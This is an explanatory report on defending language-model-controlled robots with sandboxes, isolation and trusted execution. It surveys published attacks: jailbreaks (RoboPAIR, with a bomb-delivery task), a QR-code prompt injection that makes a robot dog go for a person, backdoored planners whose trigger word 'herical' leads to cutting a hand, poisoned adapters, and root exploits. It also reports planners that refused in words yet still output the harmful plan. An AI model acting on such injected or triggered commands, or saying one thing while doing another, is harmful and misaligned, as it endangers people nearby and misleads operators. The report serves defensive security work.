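# Sandboxing, isolation and trusted execution as defences for the infrastructure of language-model-controlled robots

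## What is a language-model-controlled robot made of, and which part is its infrastructure?

A language-model-controlled robot uses a large language model to turn instructions in ordinary words into physical movement. To move the motors, the model relies on the robot's computers, an operating system (usually Linux), a graphics processor and its driver, middleware that carries messages between the robot's programs, small controllers beside the motors and, in many cases, a network link to a data centre. Together, these parts form the robot's infrastructure layer, on which the model and the control software run.

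An attacker who controls that layer does not need to trick the model. Someone who can write to the channel that carries wheel speeds can drive the robot, whatever the model outputs. Engineers have long protected other computers from such intrusions with sandboxes, partitions and secure areas inside processors. In robotics, they have tried these defences mostly on drones, rovers and industrial controllers, few of which ran a language model.

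### From an instruction to the motors and back

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, divides a robot controlled by a language model into a planning module, a translation module, an execution module and a feedback loop. The planning module is the language model. If someone says "bring me the cup" to a household robot with wheels and one arm, the model receives the sentence along with data about the scene from the robot's sensors, and breaks the task into steps: drive to the kitchen, find the cup, grasp it, drive back, and hand it over. The translation module turns each step into something the robot's other programs can execute, such as a call to a navigation function with the kitchen's coordinates.

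On many robots those programs communicate through ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2). Despite its name, ROS 2 is middleware that runs on top of an ordinary operating system and passes messages between units of software called nodes. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes three main communication patterns. A topic is a named channel, on which a camera node might publish images for any node that subscribes. A service is a request with a reply. An action suits long jobs, because the node that sends the goal receives progress reports and can cancel. For example, driving to the kitchen would be an action, and the resulting wheel speeds would be sent over a topic.

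Nodes also broadcast how the robot's coordinate frames relate. According to *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026), these relations form a tree that any node can query, so the arm's software can convert the cup's position from the camera's frame into its own. A false entry in that tree could send the gripper to the wrong place even if no one tampers with the arm's commands.

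ROS 2 pairs publishers with subscribers by topic name and message type, and any number of nodes may publish on a topic. Macenski and colleagues count this openness as an advantage because a developer can watch any topic by subscribing to it. An intruder on the same network can do the same unless the robot's designers have configured ROS 2's authentication, encryption and access control.

In the last stage, between ROS 2 and the motors, a motor controller repeatedly compares the position of each joint with its target and corrects the difference. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied an industrial robot arm, without a language model, whose control loop ran 1,000 times a second. It classes motor control as hard real-time, which means that a late result counts as a failure. It classes perception as soft real-time, so an occasional delay is tolerable, and gives user interfaces whatever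 computing time remains. Cameras and joint sensors then report the result of the movement to the planner, which can produce a new plan if, for example, the gripper has closed without gripping anything.

### Code, function calls or motor commands

Models differ in what they put out, and a defence can inspect some kinds of output far more easily than others.

Some planners write code. In *Code as Policies*, a 2023 system, the model writes Python programs that use libraries such as NumPy. Huang and colleagues warn that this invites code injection. Because Python is a general-purpose language, a program meant to fetch a cup can also open files, contact other machines and start other programs unless something restricts it.

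Other planners choose actions from a fixed list. In *DynaHMRC*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each robot in a team a finite set of actions that matched its body, such as navigating, picking and placing, and a way to message its teammates. The receiving software can refuse any action that is not on the list and check the arguments of those that are, although a permitted action with valid arguments may still be a bad idea. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planner, new in July 2026, that calls developer-defined functions and leaves movement to a separate model.

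That separate model is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and an instruction and produces motor commands directly. One example, Gemini Robotics 2, can control a full humanoid (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a stack of three networks. A slow one handles language and scenes, another produces target positions for every joint 200 times a second, and the lowest converts those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second. A filter on this stream of commands has no function names to check against a list. It can cap speed, force or position, but joint angles alone don't show whether the hand is reaching for a cup or for the kettle beside it.

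The categories mix in practice. A planner may call a function named "grasp", and the function may start a VLA.

### Where each part runs, and how fast

Planning is the slowest of the loops. In the cup errand, the planner has to choose a new step only when the last one has ended or failed. A network delay does little harm, so the planner can run in a distant data centre.

For faster models, the choice between remote and onboard computing is closer. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) compares the same navigation model running on a remote server and on an NVIDIA Jetson Thor, a computer with a graphics processor that fits on the robot. The server returned results in 196 milliseconds on average, including network time, while the Jetson Thor needed 204. The remote route also produced occasional spikes, so the report rates onboard computing as the more robust choice for tasks such as tracking.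 Figure's *Helix*, an earlier system than Helix 02, ran its vision-language model on the robot seven to nine times a second. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* is a VLA for robots that must work without an internet connection.

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a hybrid, with a large model in the cloud and a small action network on the robot. The small network combines fresh camera images with the latest planning data it has received, so the robot never stops to wait for the cloud.

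Motor control runs on the robot itself, because at 1,000 cycles a second a single 196-millisecond exchange with a server would last 196 cycles. A planner choosing the next step of an errand can tolerate a security defence that adds 50 milliseconds to its answer, but the same delay inside the motor loop would make it miss 50 cycles.

Robot builders traditionally kept the fast loops safe by running them on their own hardware. Yen and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as microcontrollers (small, simple processors) for the motors and separate Linux computers for perception. A reduced version of ROS 2, micro-ROS, runs on the microcontrollers. But manufacturers are now combining these jobs on one chip to reduce cost, weight and power consumption, and camera software and motor control then compete for the same processor cores, cache and memory. ROS does not stop a fault in one node from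 affecting a more critical one. Much of the interest in isolation on robots comes from this consolidation and would exist even without attackers.

### The vocabulary of isolation

Isolation is any arrangement that stops one program from reading or changing another, or from taking the resources it needs. The most familiar unit of isolation is the process, a running program with its own memory that other processes cannot ordinarily access. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) likens each ROS node to a process. This is roughly right, but ROS 2 developers can put several nodes in one process to save resources or reduce delay, and those nodes have no memory boundary between them.

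The kernel is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and controls access to files and devices. Root is full administrative control of that system. An intruder with root can read the camera feed, replace the motor software and switch off most of the protections that run on the same machine.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, network connections, devices and calls a program can use. Most sandboxes depend on the kernel to enforce those limits, so a flaw in the kernel can undo them. A partition is a fixed share of processor cores, memory and devices reserved for one set of software. It is enforced at a lower level, by a hypervisor (a program beneath the operating system) or a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the essentials). A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor where the hardware prevents the main operating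 system from reading or changing code and data. Arm's TrustZone is one technology for building TEEs.

Each of these guarantees depends on a trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Security engineers try to keep it small enough to examine, but learned controllers make that harder. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ with a 10-million-parameter network that handles balance and contact. If a safety guarantee depends on the robot staying upright, that network is part of the trusted computing base, and nobody can review it line by line as they could the C++.

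Protection can mean confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, such as the camera images of the kitchen. Integrity means that they cannot alter data or code, such as the force with which the gripper closes on the cup. Availability means that a task runs and finishes before its deadline, even under attack. A robot arm may hit something if its controller freezes for half a second, whereas the same freeze in a program on an office computer is an annoyance. A defence can provide one of these properties without another. For example, a TEE may keep the motor controller's code intact while the main operating system denies it the processor time to run.

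### The infrastructure layer in the research literature

In a survey submitted in December 2025, Huang and colleagues sort defences for language-model-controlled robots into six system layers. The right-hand column applies each layer to the cup errand.

| Layer | Defences in the survey | On the way to the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and data | Filters for unsafe sensor inputs and prompts | Discard an instruction that someone has written on a kitchen note |
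| Cognition and planning | Guardrails and planners that intervene in the model's reasoning | Reject a plan to throw the cup (RoboGuard is a check of this type) |
| Control and execution | Controllers that correct unsafe movement | Slow the arm near a person |
| World model and context | Maps and stored state that tie safety rules to real objects | Mark the stairs as off limits |
| Interfaces and integration | Schemas, pipelines and safety policies | Accept coordinates only in a set format |
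| Infrastructure | Sandboxing, isolation and trusted execution | Keep the planner's code out of the motor controller's memory |

The survey's only sentence on the infrastructure layer cites one source, *CEE: An inference-time jailbreak defense for embodied intelligence via subspace concept rotation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. An inference-time defence acts while the model is computing its answer, and "concept rotation" changes the model's internal activations, the numbers that represent concepts inside the network. This kind of technique belongs to the planner. It doesn't limit which files a program can open or protect memory from an intruder with root access.

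Elsewhere Huang and colleagues credit CEE with "policy gates and controlled execution environments". The entry may come from a misread abbreviation, since "controlled execution environment" has the same initials, but this is a guess.

Two other surveys also lack a category for computing infrastructure, so the evidence of a gap doesn't rest on one misplaced citation. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers, including some on hardware-level attacks, under five headings: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and agentic systems. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses an architecture of perception, reasoning, planning and control, and the physical environment. Huang, Li and colleagues, a different team, analysed the security of the Unitree Go2 robot and wrote that the system stack beyond model jailbreaks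 "remains largely unexplored".

Part of the gap comes from how the surveyors searched. Huang, V B and colleagues excluded studies of language-model security in purely digital settings and studies of robot security without language models. That rule leaves out a sandbox for a coding assistant and a TEE for a drone's flight controller, although either might protect the robot that fetches the cup. The near-empty layer therefore shows that few researchers had studied the infrastructure of language-model-controlled robots as a subject of its own by the end of 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about whether usable defences existed.

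## Who can attack the infrastructure, and how well protected are robots on sale?

An intruder can reach a robot's computers by several routes, and a defence against one may not protect against another. For example, a password on the Bluetooth interface does not stop an intruder who has broken into the manufacturer's servers.

Most published attacks need no contact with the machine. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. Those counts partly reflect where researchers chose to look.

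The table sorts attackers by where they start. Among the defences it lists, a gateway is the only program that can reach the robot. It runs outside the sandbox and forwards only listed calls. A guardrail checks what a plan or command would do, rather than which program may issue it. With secure boot, the processor checks a digital signature on each piece of software before starting it.

| Starting point | What the attacker controls at the start | What could contain the attack |
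|---|---|---|
| Radio or network range | Messages to any Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or network service that accepts them | A login on every service, a sandbox around each one, a separate partition for the motors |
| The maker's cloud service | Settings, stored memories and remote commands, often for a whole fleet | Narrow permissions in the cloud, limits on the robot that the cloud cannot change |
| A malicious software package | Code running with the rights of whichever program loaded it | A sandbox, separate processes, keys held in a TEE |
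| The link to a cloud model | Messages in both directions, if the link lacks protection | Encryption and authentication, a gateway on the robot |
| The owner's hands | Storage, circuit boards and unlimited time | Secure boot, keys in hardware, a different key for each robot |
| The planner, jailbroken or backdoored | Whatever code or function calls the robot accepts from it | A sandbox and gateway against break-outs, a guardrail against harmful use of permitted calls |

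### Strangers within range

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain root access to the Locomotion PC of the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. This computer runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes an attack that starts on the same network as the robot and rates its severity 8.7 out of 10. The attack chains three weaknesses: a network bridge accepted control messages without a login, any program on the robot could read an encryption key, and an upload function could write files outside their intended folder. A service that ran scripts as root then gave the attacker control of the whole computer. Ordinary isolation should have broken this chain. A sandbox could have confined the upload function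 to its own folder, and running the script service without root would have restricted the attacker to one limited account.

The other route starts within Bluetooth range and needs no pairing. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the later stages required the robot's secret key, which Unitree's cloud service would supply to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. With the key, an intruder could reach the Wi-Fi set-up code, where a memory error gave root access. Laflamme says that an infected G1 could attack another, but tested this on only two robots in one room.

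Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, which stops the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it. Someone who already has the key, or an account tied to that robot, could still try the remaining steps. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware version that fixed either flaw. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I. had identified version 1.5.5.0, which Unitree released on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack chain, though Laflamme has not verified that.

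A year earlier, in September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a similar flaw in the Bluetooth interface that sets up Wi-Fi on four Unitree models, two humanoid and two four-legged. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that this flaw also gave attackers root access and could let an attack spread from robot to robot.

The problem affects more than one company. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, had an administration page that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could open without a login. An intruder could use the page to watch the robot's cameras and steer it. Another flaw let an attacker cut off the real operator. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December 2026 that INCIBE's advisory listed no fix for either flaw.

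### The maker's cloud, and the owner who opens it

Energize Lab sells Eiliko, a small companion robot that talks through a language model. *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (TechSpot, October 2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active Eiliko robots. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles.

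Azdoufal could also change what the robots said. A reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko, and Azdoufal remotely altered its stored memory. The robot then called the reporter Martha and claimed that Martha's parents had died in a car accident. The model kept some of its training and still warned the reporter against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it delivered sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said that an attacker could make such changes to the whole fleet at once.

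A sandbox on the robot would not have prevented this, because the false memories came from the server the robot normally trusts. An Eiliko can do harm mainly through words. If a robot with arms took its planner's instructions from a similar server, its last protection would be limits on the robot itself, such as a maximum force that no cloud message can raise.

Earlier in 2026, Azdoufal had found a comparable weakness by accident while trying to steer a DJI Romo robot vacuum with a video game controller. An AI tool helped with the hack, which gave access to live video from 7,000 homes, according to Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026). The article adds that DJI has reportedly fixed the fault. Fortune (2026) connects the case to the principle of least privilege, which means giving each account or key only the access it needs.

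Shark's vacuums violated the same principle. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted the digital certificate from one vacuum and used it to control another. On models with the hardware, this gave access to the camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that SharkNinja fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026.

Both vacuum cases began with an owner tinkering with a device at home. Keeping the certificate in a TEE would make it harder to copy, although some TEEs are vulnerable to people with physical access. An owner may also be able to misuse the certificate without copying it, by getting the vacuum to use it for unauthorised commands. Restricting each certificate to one vacuum removes most of what an attacker gains from copying or misusing it, and a manufacturer can do this without changing any hardware.

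Owners sometimes attack their own robots. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao described how they altered the software of Unitree's G1 AIR, a consumer model, to unlock movements the company had disabled. Secure boot can prevent this kind of change, but it also takes away some of the owner's control over the robot.

### Packages and model add-ons

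Robot software includes many third-party components. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots with large AI models, describes an experiment in which a malicious package for SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2, stole the robot's credentials. An attacker could then use those credentials to send false control or perception messages that passed authentication. A tampered container, which bundles ROS 2 programs with everything they need to run, could enter by the same route.

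Robot builders can also download LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a general language model to a particular job, much as they would any other package. In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) hid backdoors in such adapters for robots that run ROS 2. They poisoned either the model's reasoning in ordinary language or the structured commands it sends to the robot. Gong and colleagues explain that poisoning the commands worked more reliably because the backdoor survived translation into something the robot could execute.

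As a countermeasure, Xie and Wei-Kocsis had another language model compare each command with the user's original instruction. This check reduced the number of substituted commands but added substantial delay. A signature on the adapter would be faster to check, but it proves only who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, so it would still be valid if the publisher had trained the adapter on poisoned data.

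### Someone on the line to the model

When the planner runs in a data centre, each plan reaches the robot over a network. In *From Prompts to Motors*, Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025) tested what an attacker on that network could do. They added a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to a commercial robot vacuum and used it to run object detection and exchange messages with ChatGPT. The attacker could read, insert and alter these messages but had no control over the model or the vacuum's own software.

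Gong and colleagues tried four attacks with three versions of ChatGPT, two on the model's input and two on its output. The attacker could bypass safety rules, override motor commands and give the user false reports. In one of their examples, the attacker removes an obstacle from the description sent to the model. A well-behaved model would then plan a movement that hits the obstacle, and nothing in its output would look suspicious.

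Reports from the robot are as vulnerable as commands to it. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) lists threats to a robot link by link, including tampering with status messages so that the planner loses track of what the robot has done. On the cup errand, a forged "grasp succeeded" message would send the robot back from the kitchen with an empty gripper. A forged failure message could make it close the gripper again on a cup it already holds.

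Standard encryption with authentication at both ends should stop this attacker, and websites have used it for decades. But even with encryption, in research that Gong and colleagues cite, the size and timing of packets still revealed when a robot vacuum was cleaning or which movements an industrial robot was making.

### The planner as the attacker

Sandboxing matters most when the dangerous code or command comes from the robot's own planner. An outsider may have prompted the model to produce it, or someone may have trained the model to behave that way.

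The standard early demonstration of jailbreaking a robot is RoboPAIR, from *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024). It uses three language models against the one in the robot. An attacker model writes a prompt, and the robot's model responds. A judge model scores the response from one to ten for harmfulness, and a syntax-checker model scores whether the robot could execute the code in it. The attacker model receives both scores and writes a new prompt, for up to ten rounds.

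Robey and colleagues tested RoboPAIR on a self-driving model with full access to its internals, on a wheeled Jackal robot with partial knowledge of the system, and on a Unitree Go2 robot dog that they could reach only by voice. RoboPAIR often succeeded on every task, including delivering a bomb and colliding with people. The planners were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and an open driving model, all long superseded, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. A more lasting lesson is that a polite refusal doesn't prove safety, since Huang and colleagues describe models that refused a command in words and still produced the executable plan for it.

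RoboPAIR produced harmful actions through the robot's normal functions, whereas Qu and colleagues used the planner to break into the underlying computer. With one spoken or typed sentence, they jailbroke the language-model agent on a Unitree humanoid and then ran commands as root. Combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this gave them a path to any G1 connected to the internet. A sandbox around the agent addresses the step from a jailbroken model to control of the operating system.

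An attacker doesn't have to talk to the robot as its user. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 attacked a Unitree Go2 using only its camera and microphone, with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 as planners. A QR code contained an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the robot's behaviour changed markedly after it read the code, and that speech near the microphone could also make it more aggressive. The report shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates.

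BT6 also found a built-in skill named "attack_people" in the Go2's firmware, and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. A gateway with a short list of permitted calls could stop the planner from using either, but blocking "run" and "jump" as well would make the robot much less useful.

Consistent with the demonstration, a team led from UC Santa Cruz (2026) found that misleading text on signs and posters can hijack an autonomous system's decisions.

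Altered camera images can be as effective as hidden instructions. In a test called RoboSpoof, researchers gave five recent models control of a real two-armed robot and set them dangerous tasks, such as stabbing an object that was actually a baby doll. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reports that the models attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials when the images were clear. When the researchers blurred the images, attempts rose to 263 of 300. When they made the doll look like an apple on the video feed and disguised the other hazards in similar ways, the figure was 291. A separate model judged the attempts and nobody checked the final position of the objects, so the numbers measure how often the models chose to act, not how often the robot would have injured someone.

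The five models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so this weakness is not limited to old planners. The infrastructure layer matters even when the model is well trained, because an intruder who controls the camera driver, or can publish on its ROS 2 topic, could swap the images in the same way. Protecting that channel keeps the intruder out but does not prevent errors caused by a dirty lens.

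### A planner with a secret word

Unlike a jailbreak, which has to get past the model's training, a backdoor is part of that training. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that share one language model on a central server. Each robot adds its own soft prompt to every request, a short series of trained numbers that steers the model towards that robot's job. The attacker supplies the training data for the soft prompt or has access to the tuning process, and never touches the robot or the central model.

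Most of the experiments poisoned a tenth of the training examples. Training then pushed the planner towards the correct plan on ordinary requests and, at the same time, towards a harmful plan on requests containing a trigger word. The triggers were chosen with an optimisation procedure and were typically nonsense words such as "herical".

In seven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, a trigger produced the harmful steps 97.3% to 100% of the time. Ordinary requests got a safe answer at least 99.4% of the time, so normal testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem. With many triggers, choosing the words by optimisation made accidental activation less common. Unrelated words set off the harmful plan in up to 71.6% of cases when ten triggers were picked by hand, but this fell to 2.5% with ten optimised triggers.

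The team then used a real robot arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a toy hand. Given the request "serve apple herical", the planner generated commands for the robot to put the apple on the cutting board, pick up the knife and cut the hand. This was a demonstration, and the team reported no success rate for the physical robot.

Almost every defence in the infrastructure layer would struggle to stop MuTRAP. A sandbox would not block finding, grabbing or cutting, because a kitchen robot is permitted to do all three. Attestation, in which hardware provides signed evidence of the software a device has loaded, would correctly show that the central model is unchanged. It could also cover the soft prompt, but that check would pass too if the manufacturer had approved the poisoned version. The best hope is a guardrail that examines the robot's plan. According to *AI-powered robots can be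 tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026), the MuTRAP group has built one with a language model and presented both the attack and the guardrail at a robotics conference in 2026.

### What protection comes with the robot

Most evidence about the security of robots on sale comes from flaws that researchers publish, so a much-studied brand such as Unitree looks worse than one nobody has examined. Still, the published findings show that several basic protections are poor in the robots studied.

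NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in how Unitree protects its firmware updates. Unitree encrypts them, but an attacker can obtain the key material, alter an update and have the robot accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every model that Unitree sold as of 26 February 2026. A digital signature avoids this weakness because the manufacturer keeps the signing key and the robot holds only a public key, which can check a signature but not create one.

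Unitree's services also ran with more privileges than they needed. Both of Laflamme's routes gave an attacker root access because the last program in each chain already ran as root. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) traces the Bluetooth route to a set-up service that passed an intruder's data to a command running as root. BT6 also reported that an attacker could affect the part of the Go2's storage that a factory reset relies on. If so, resetting a compromised robot might not remove the intruder.

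Hardware is less of an obstacle. NVIDIA's developer documentation for its Jetson Orin boards, which many robot builders use, describes both secure boot and OP-TEE, an open-source system for running a TEE on Arm TrustZone. But secure boot does nothing until the manufacturer writes the fingerprint of its key into one-time fuses on the chip. A buyer who sees "Jetson" on a specification sheet therefore can't tell whether these protections are turned on.

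Fixes for robot security flaws are slow or hard to verify. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 (about 50%) of the 255 robot-specific flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches blames manufacturers' lack of accountability, which shifts the burden of security to users.

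### What EU law will require

Two EU laws move some of that burden back to the manufacturer. The Machinery Regulation, as adopted, applies from 20 January 2027 and requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must record interventions in that software, and its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard.

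The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with a data connection, along with any cloud processing by the manufacturer that the product needs to work, which includes services like those behind the Eiliko and the robot vacuums. Manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable flaws, configure them securely by default, prevent unauthorised access and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Under the adopted text, most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, however, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours.

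Neither law prescribes a sandbox or a TEE, so manufacturers can choose how to meet the requirements. The reporting duty covers robots already in use, but the Act's design requirements do not apply to a robot placed on the EU market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it later.

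## How is code written by a language model confined on a robot?

Planners that write robot programs go back to *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model turned "if you see an orange, move backwards" into two lines of Python. One line calls an object detector and the other sets the robot's velocity. Programs like this ran on several real robots, including one in a kitchen.

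### Code inside the robot's own process

Before running a program, the system searched the program's text for import statements, names that begin with two underscores, and calls to `exec` and `eval`, two functions that run text as code. If it found none of these, it ran the program in the same process with Python's own `exec` and gave it access to the functions that move the robot.

The kernel grants permissions to a process, not to separate pieces of code inside it. Generated code that runs in the robot software's process can therefore use whatever that software can use, including its files, its network connections, any passwords in its memory and its link to the motors. Searching the generated code for forbidden words doesn't remove this access, and the search can miss harmful code. Python normally supplies its built-in functions to any code that `exec` runs, and one of them, `open`, reads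 and writes files without an import. A program can also assemble a forbidden name from harmless fragments while it runs, and an endless loop contains no forbidden words.

The filter was reasonable for a laboratory in 2022, since it mainly had to catch mistakes. It is a poor defence against an attacker because it has no more privileges than the code it inspects. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026) found a similar weakness in four general-purpose agents that run on ordinary computers rather than robots. All four enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level as the software that processed incoming text. Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model as an operating system treats a user, trusting it with nothing directly and passing its every request through a more privileged program.

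### Rights that the Linux kernel can take away

The first step is to run the generated code in its own process. That process still inherits the rights of the account that started it, but Linux has several ways to remove them.

Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. A process in a new network namespace has no connection to the outside until someone sets one up. Control groups cap how much processor time and memory a set of processes can use. Linux also divides root's power into capabilities, such as the right to reconfigure the network. A process that has dropped a capability cannot use that power even if it runs as root. Docker combines these features into containers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Docker as the most common way to isolate model-written code, with a fresh container for each run.

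Two other features, Landlock and seccomp, provide finer control. Landlock lets an ordinary program give up access to files and TCP connections. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel. It can stop a program from starting others, but it can't filter requests by file name, so developers often pair it with Landlock. A process can't remove either restriction after applying it to itself.

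A useful sandbox can be simple. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes one for agents that type commands into a computer and don't control a robot. A network namespace removes outside connections. Landlock lets the agent write only to one folder and read only from that folder and a fixed set of system folders. A watchdog in the parent process kills the whole session when time runs out. A text filter also blocks commands, such as recursive deletion, that would do harm even inside the permitted folder.

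These restrictions should add little delay. The kernel sets up a namespace once, runs a short seccomp check on each system call, and checks Landlock rules when a program opens a file. Pure calculation, such as finding the angle for grasping a cup, triggers almost none of these checks. However, all of these restrictions depend on the single kernel that the program shares with the robot software.

### A second kernel, a virtual machine or WebAssembly

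Stronger sandboxes put a layer between the program and the host's kernel. gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the sandboxed code's system calls, so the code has far less contact with the real kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) notes that this slows programs that make many system calls, but gives no figure. Code that reads thousands of small image files would slow down more than code that works on a few images already in memory.

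A lightweight virtual machine has its own complete kernel. To reach the host, an attacker would normally have to break out of that kernel and then through the hypervisor beneath it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that the cloud service E2B uses the Firecracker software to start such a machine in under 200 milliseconds. An operator can hide most of that delay by keeping a few machines running in advance.

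WebAssembly is an instruction format that first became common in web browsers. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory, makes no system calls, and can call only the functions that the host program supplies. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) lists WebAssembly among the options for running untrusted agent code. WebAssembly suits a robot in principle, because the host could supply only "move the gripper" and "take a picture". In practice, running Python code this way requires a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, along with compiled versions of libraries such as OpenCV.

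| Mechanism | What it blocks | What it still shares with the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces, control groups, dropped capabilities | Access to other networks and processes, overuse of processor and memory, administrative operations | The kernel | Mostly set-up time |
| Seccomp and Landlock | Forbidden system calls, and files and TCP connections outside the permitted set | The kernel, through the calls that remain | A short check per system call or file opening |
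| gVisor | Direct use of most of the host kernel | The host kernel, through the fewer calls that gVisor makes | Slower system calls |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Direct use of the host kernel | The hypervisor and the hardware | Start-up (under 200 milliseconds at E2B) and memory for a second kernel |
| WebAssembly | Every function the host does not supply | The WebAssembly runtime, usually inside a host process | Compilation, and slower calculation than ordinary machine code |

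Confining code is harder on a robot because the robot depends on cameras, graphics processors and motors. A program in a virtual machine cannot use a graphics processor unless the host hands over the device or offers a service that does the work. Handing over the device gives untrusted code direct access to hardware. It is usually safer to keep the devices outside the sandbox and let the code inside request results.

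### Every effect has to pass the check

Code written by a language model has to be able to move the robot, so its sandbox needs an exit. The designer leaves only one and puts a check there. This follows the principle of complete mediation, which requires every effect the code has outside the sandbox to pass the check. For example, a gateway that inspects each request to drive forward can be bypassed if the code can also publish wheel speeds directly on a ROS 2 topic.

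Narasimha applies the principle to agents that manage clusters of servers. The agent has no network route to the cluster's control interface. Programs behind a gateway hold the passwords and carry out approved requests. The control interface also enforces a few rules itself, such as blocking an agent from shutting down a service completely, so those rules would hold even if the agent stole a password and bypassed the gateway. On a robot, a speed limit in the motor controller could serve the same purpose. Narasimha's design is a proposal without measurements, but two robot systems from 2026 have put similar ideas into practice.

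### HexaShell: a locked worker and a host that owns the robot

*HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model controls robot arms by writing one short piece of Python at a time. After each piece, the model reads the printed results and looks at any camera images it requested, then writes the next. The model has 14 basic tools: four for motion, five for perception, and five for the state of the robot and the task. The main motion tool, `goto`, moves an arm's gripper to a given position and angle.

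The generated code runs in a worker process, while a separate host process controls the arms, cameras and perception software. When the code calls `goto`, the worker forwards the request to the host, which is in effect the gateway, and waits for the answer.

The worker first loads the libraries it will need and then locks itself in:

- Landlock leaves it read access to a few folders, such as the Python installation and system libraries, plus a workspace of its own, and blocks every TCP connection.
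- Seccomp blocks the network sockets that Landlock doesn't cover. It also stops the worker from starting new programs or processes and from interfering with existing ones.
- A separate limit caps the processor time that each piece of code may use.

The worker also blocks imports of modules outside a short list. This resembles the filter in *Code as Policies*, but Gao and colleagues state that these limits "are not the boundary" and use them only to give the model clear error messages. If a program bypasses the list, Landlock and seccomp still apply.

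The sandbox is only 806 lines of code, which one person could review. The trusted computing base is much larger because it also includes the Linux kernel and the host process. The host process contains thousands of lines of vision and motion software and has to interpret requests from untrusted code, so a malformed request that triggered a bug there could do harm without breaking Landlock or seccomp.

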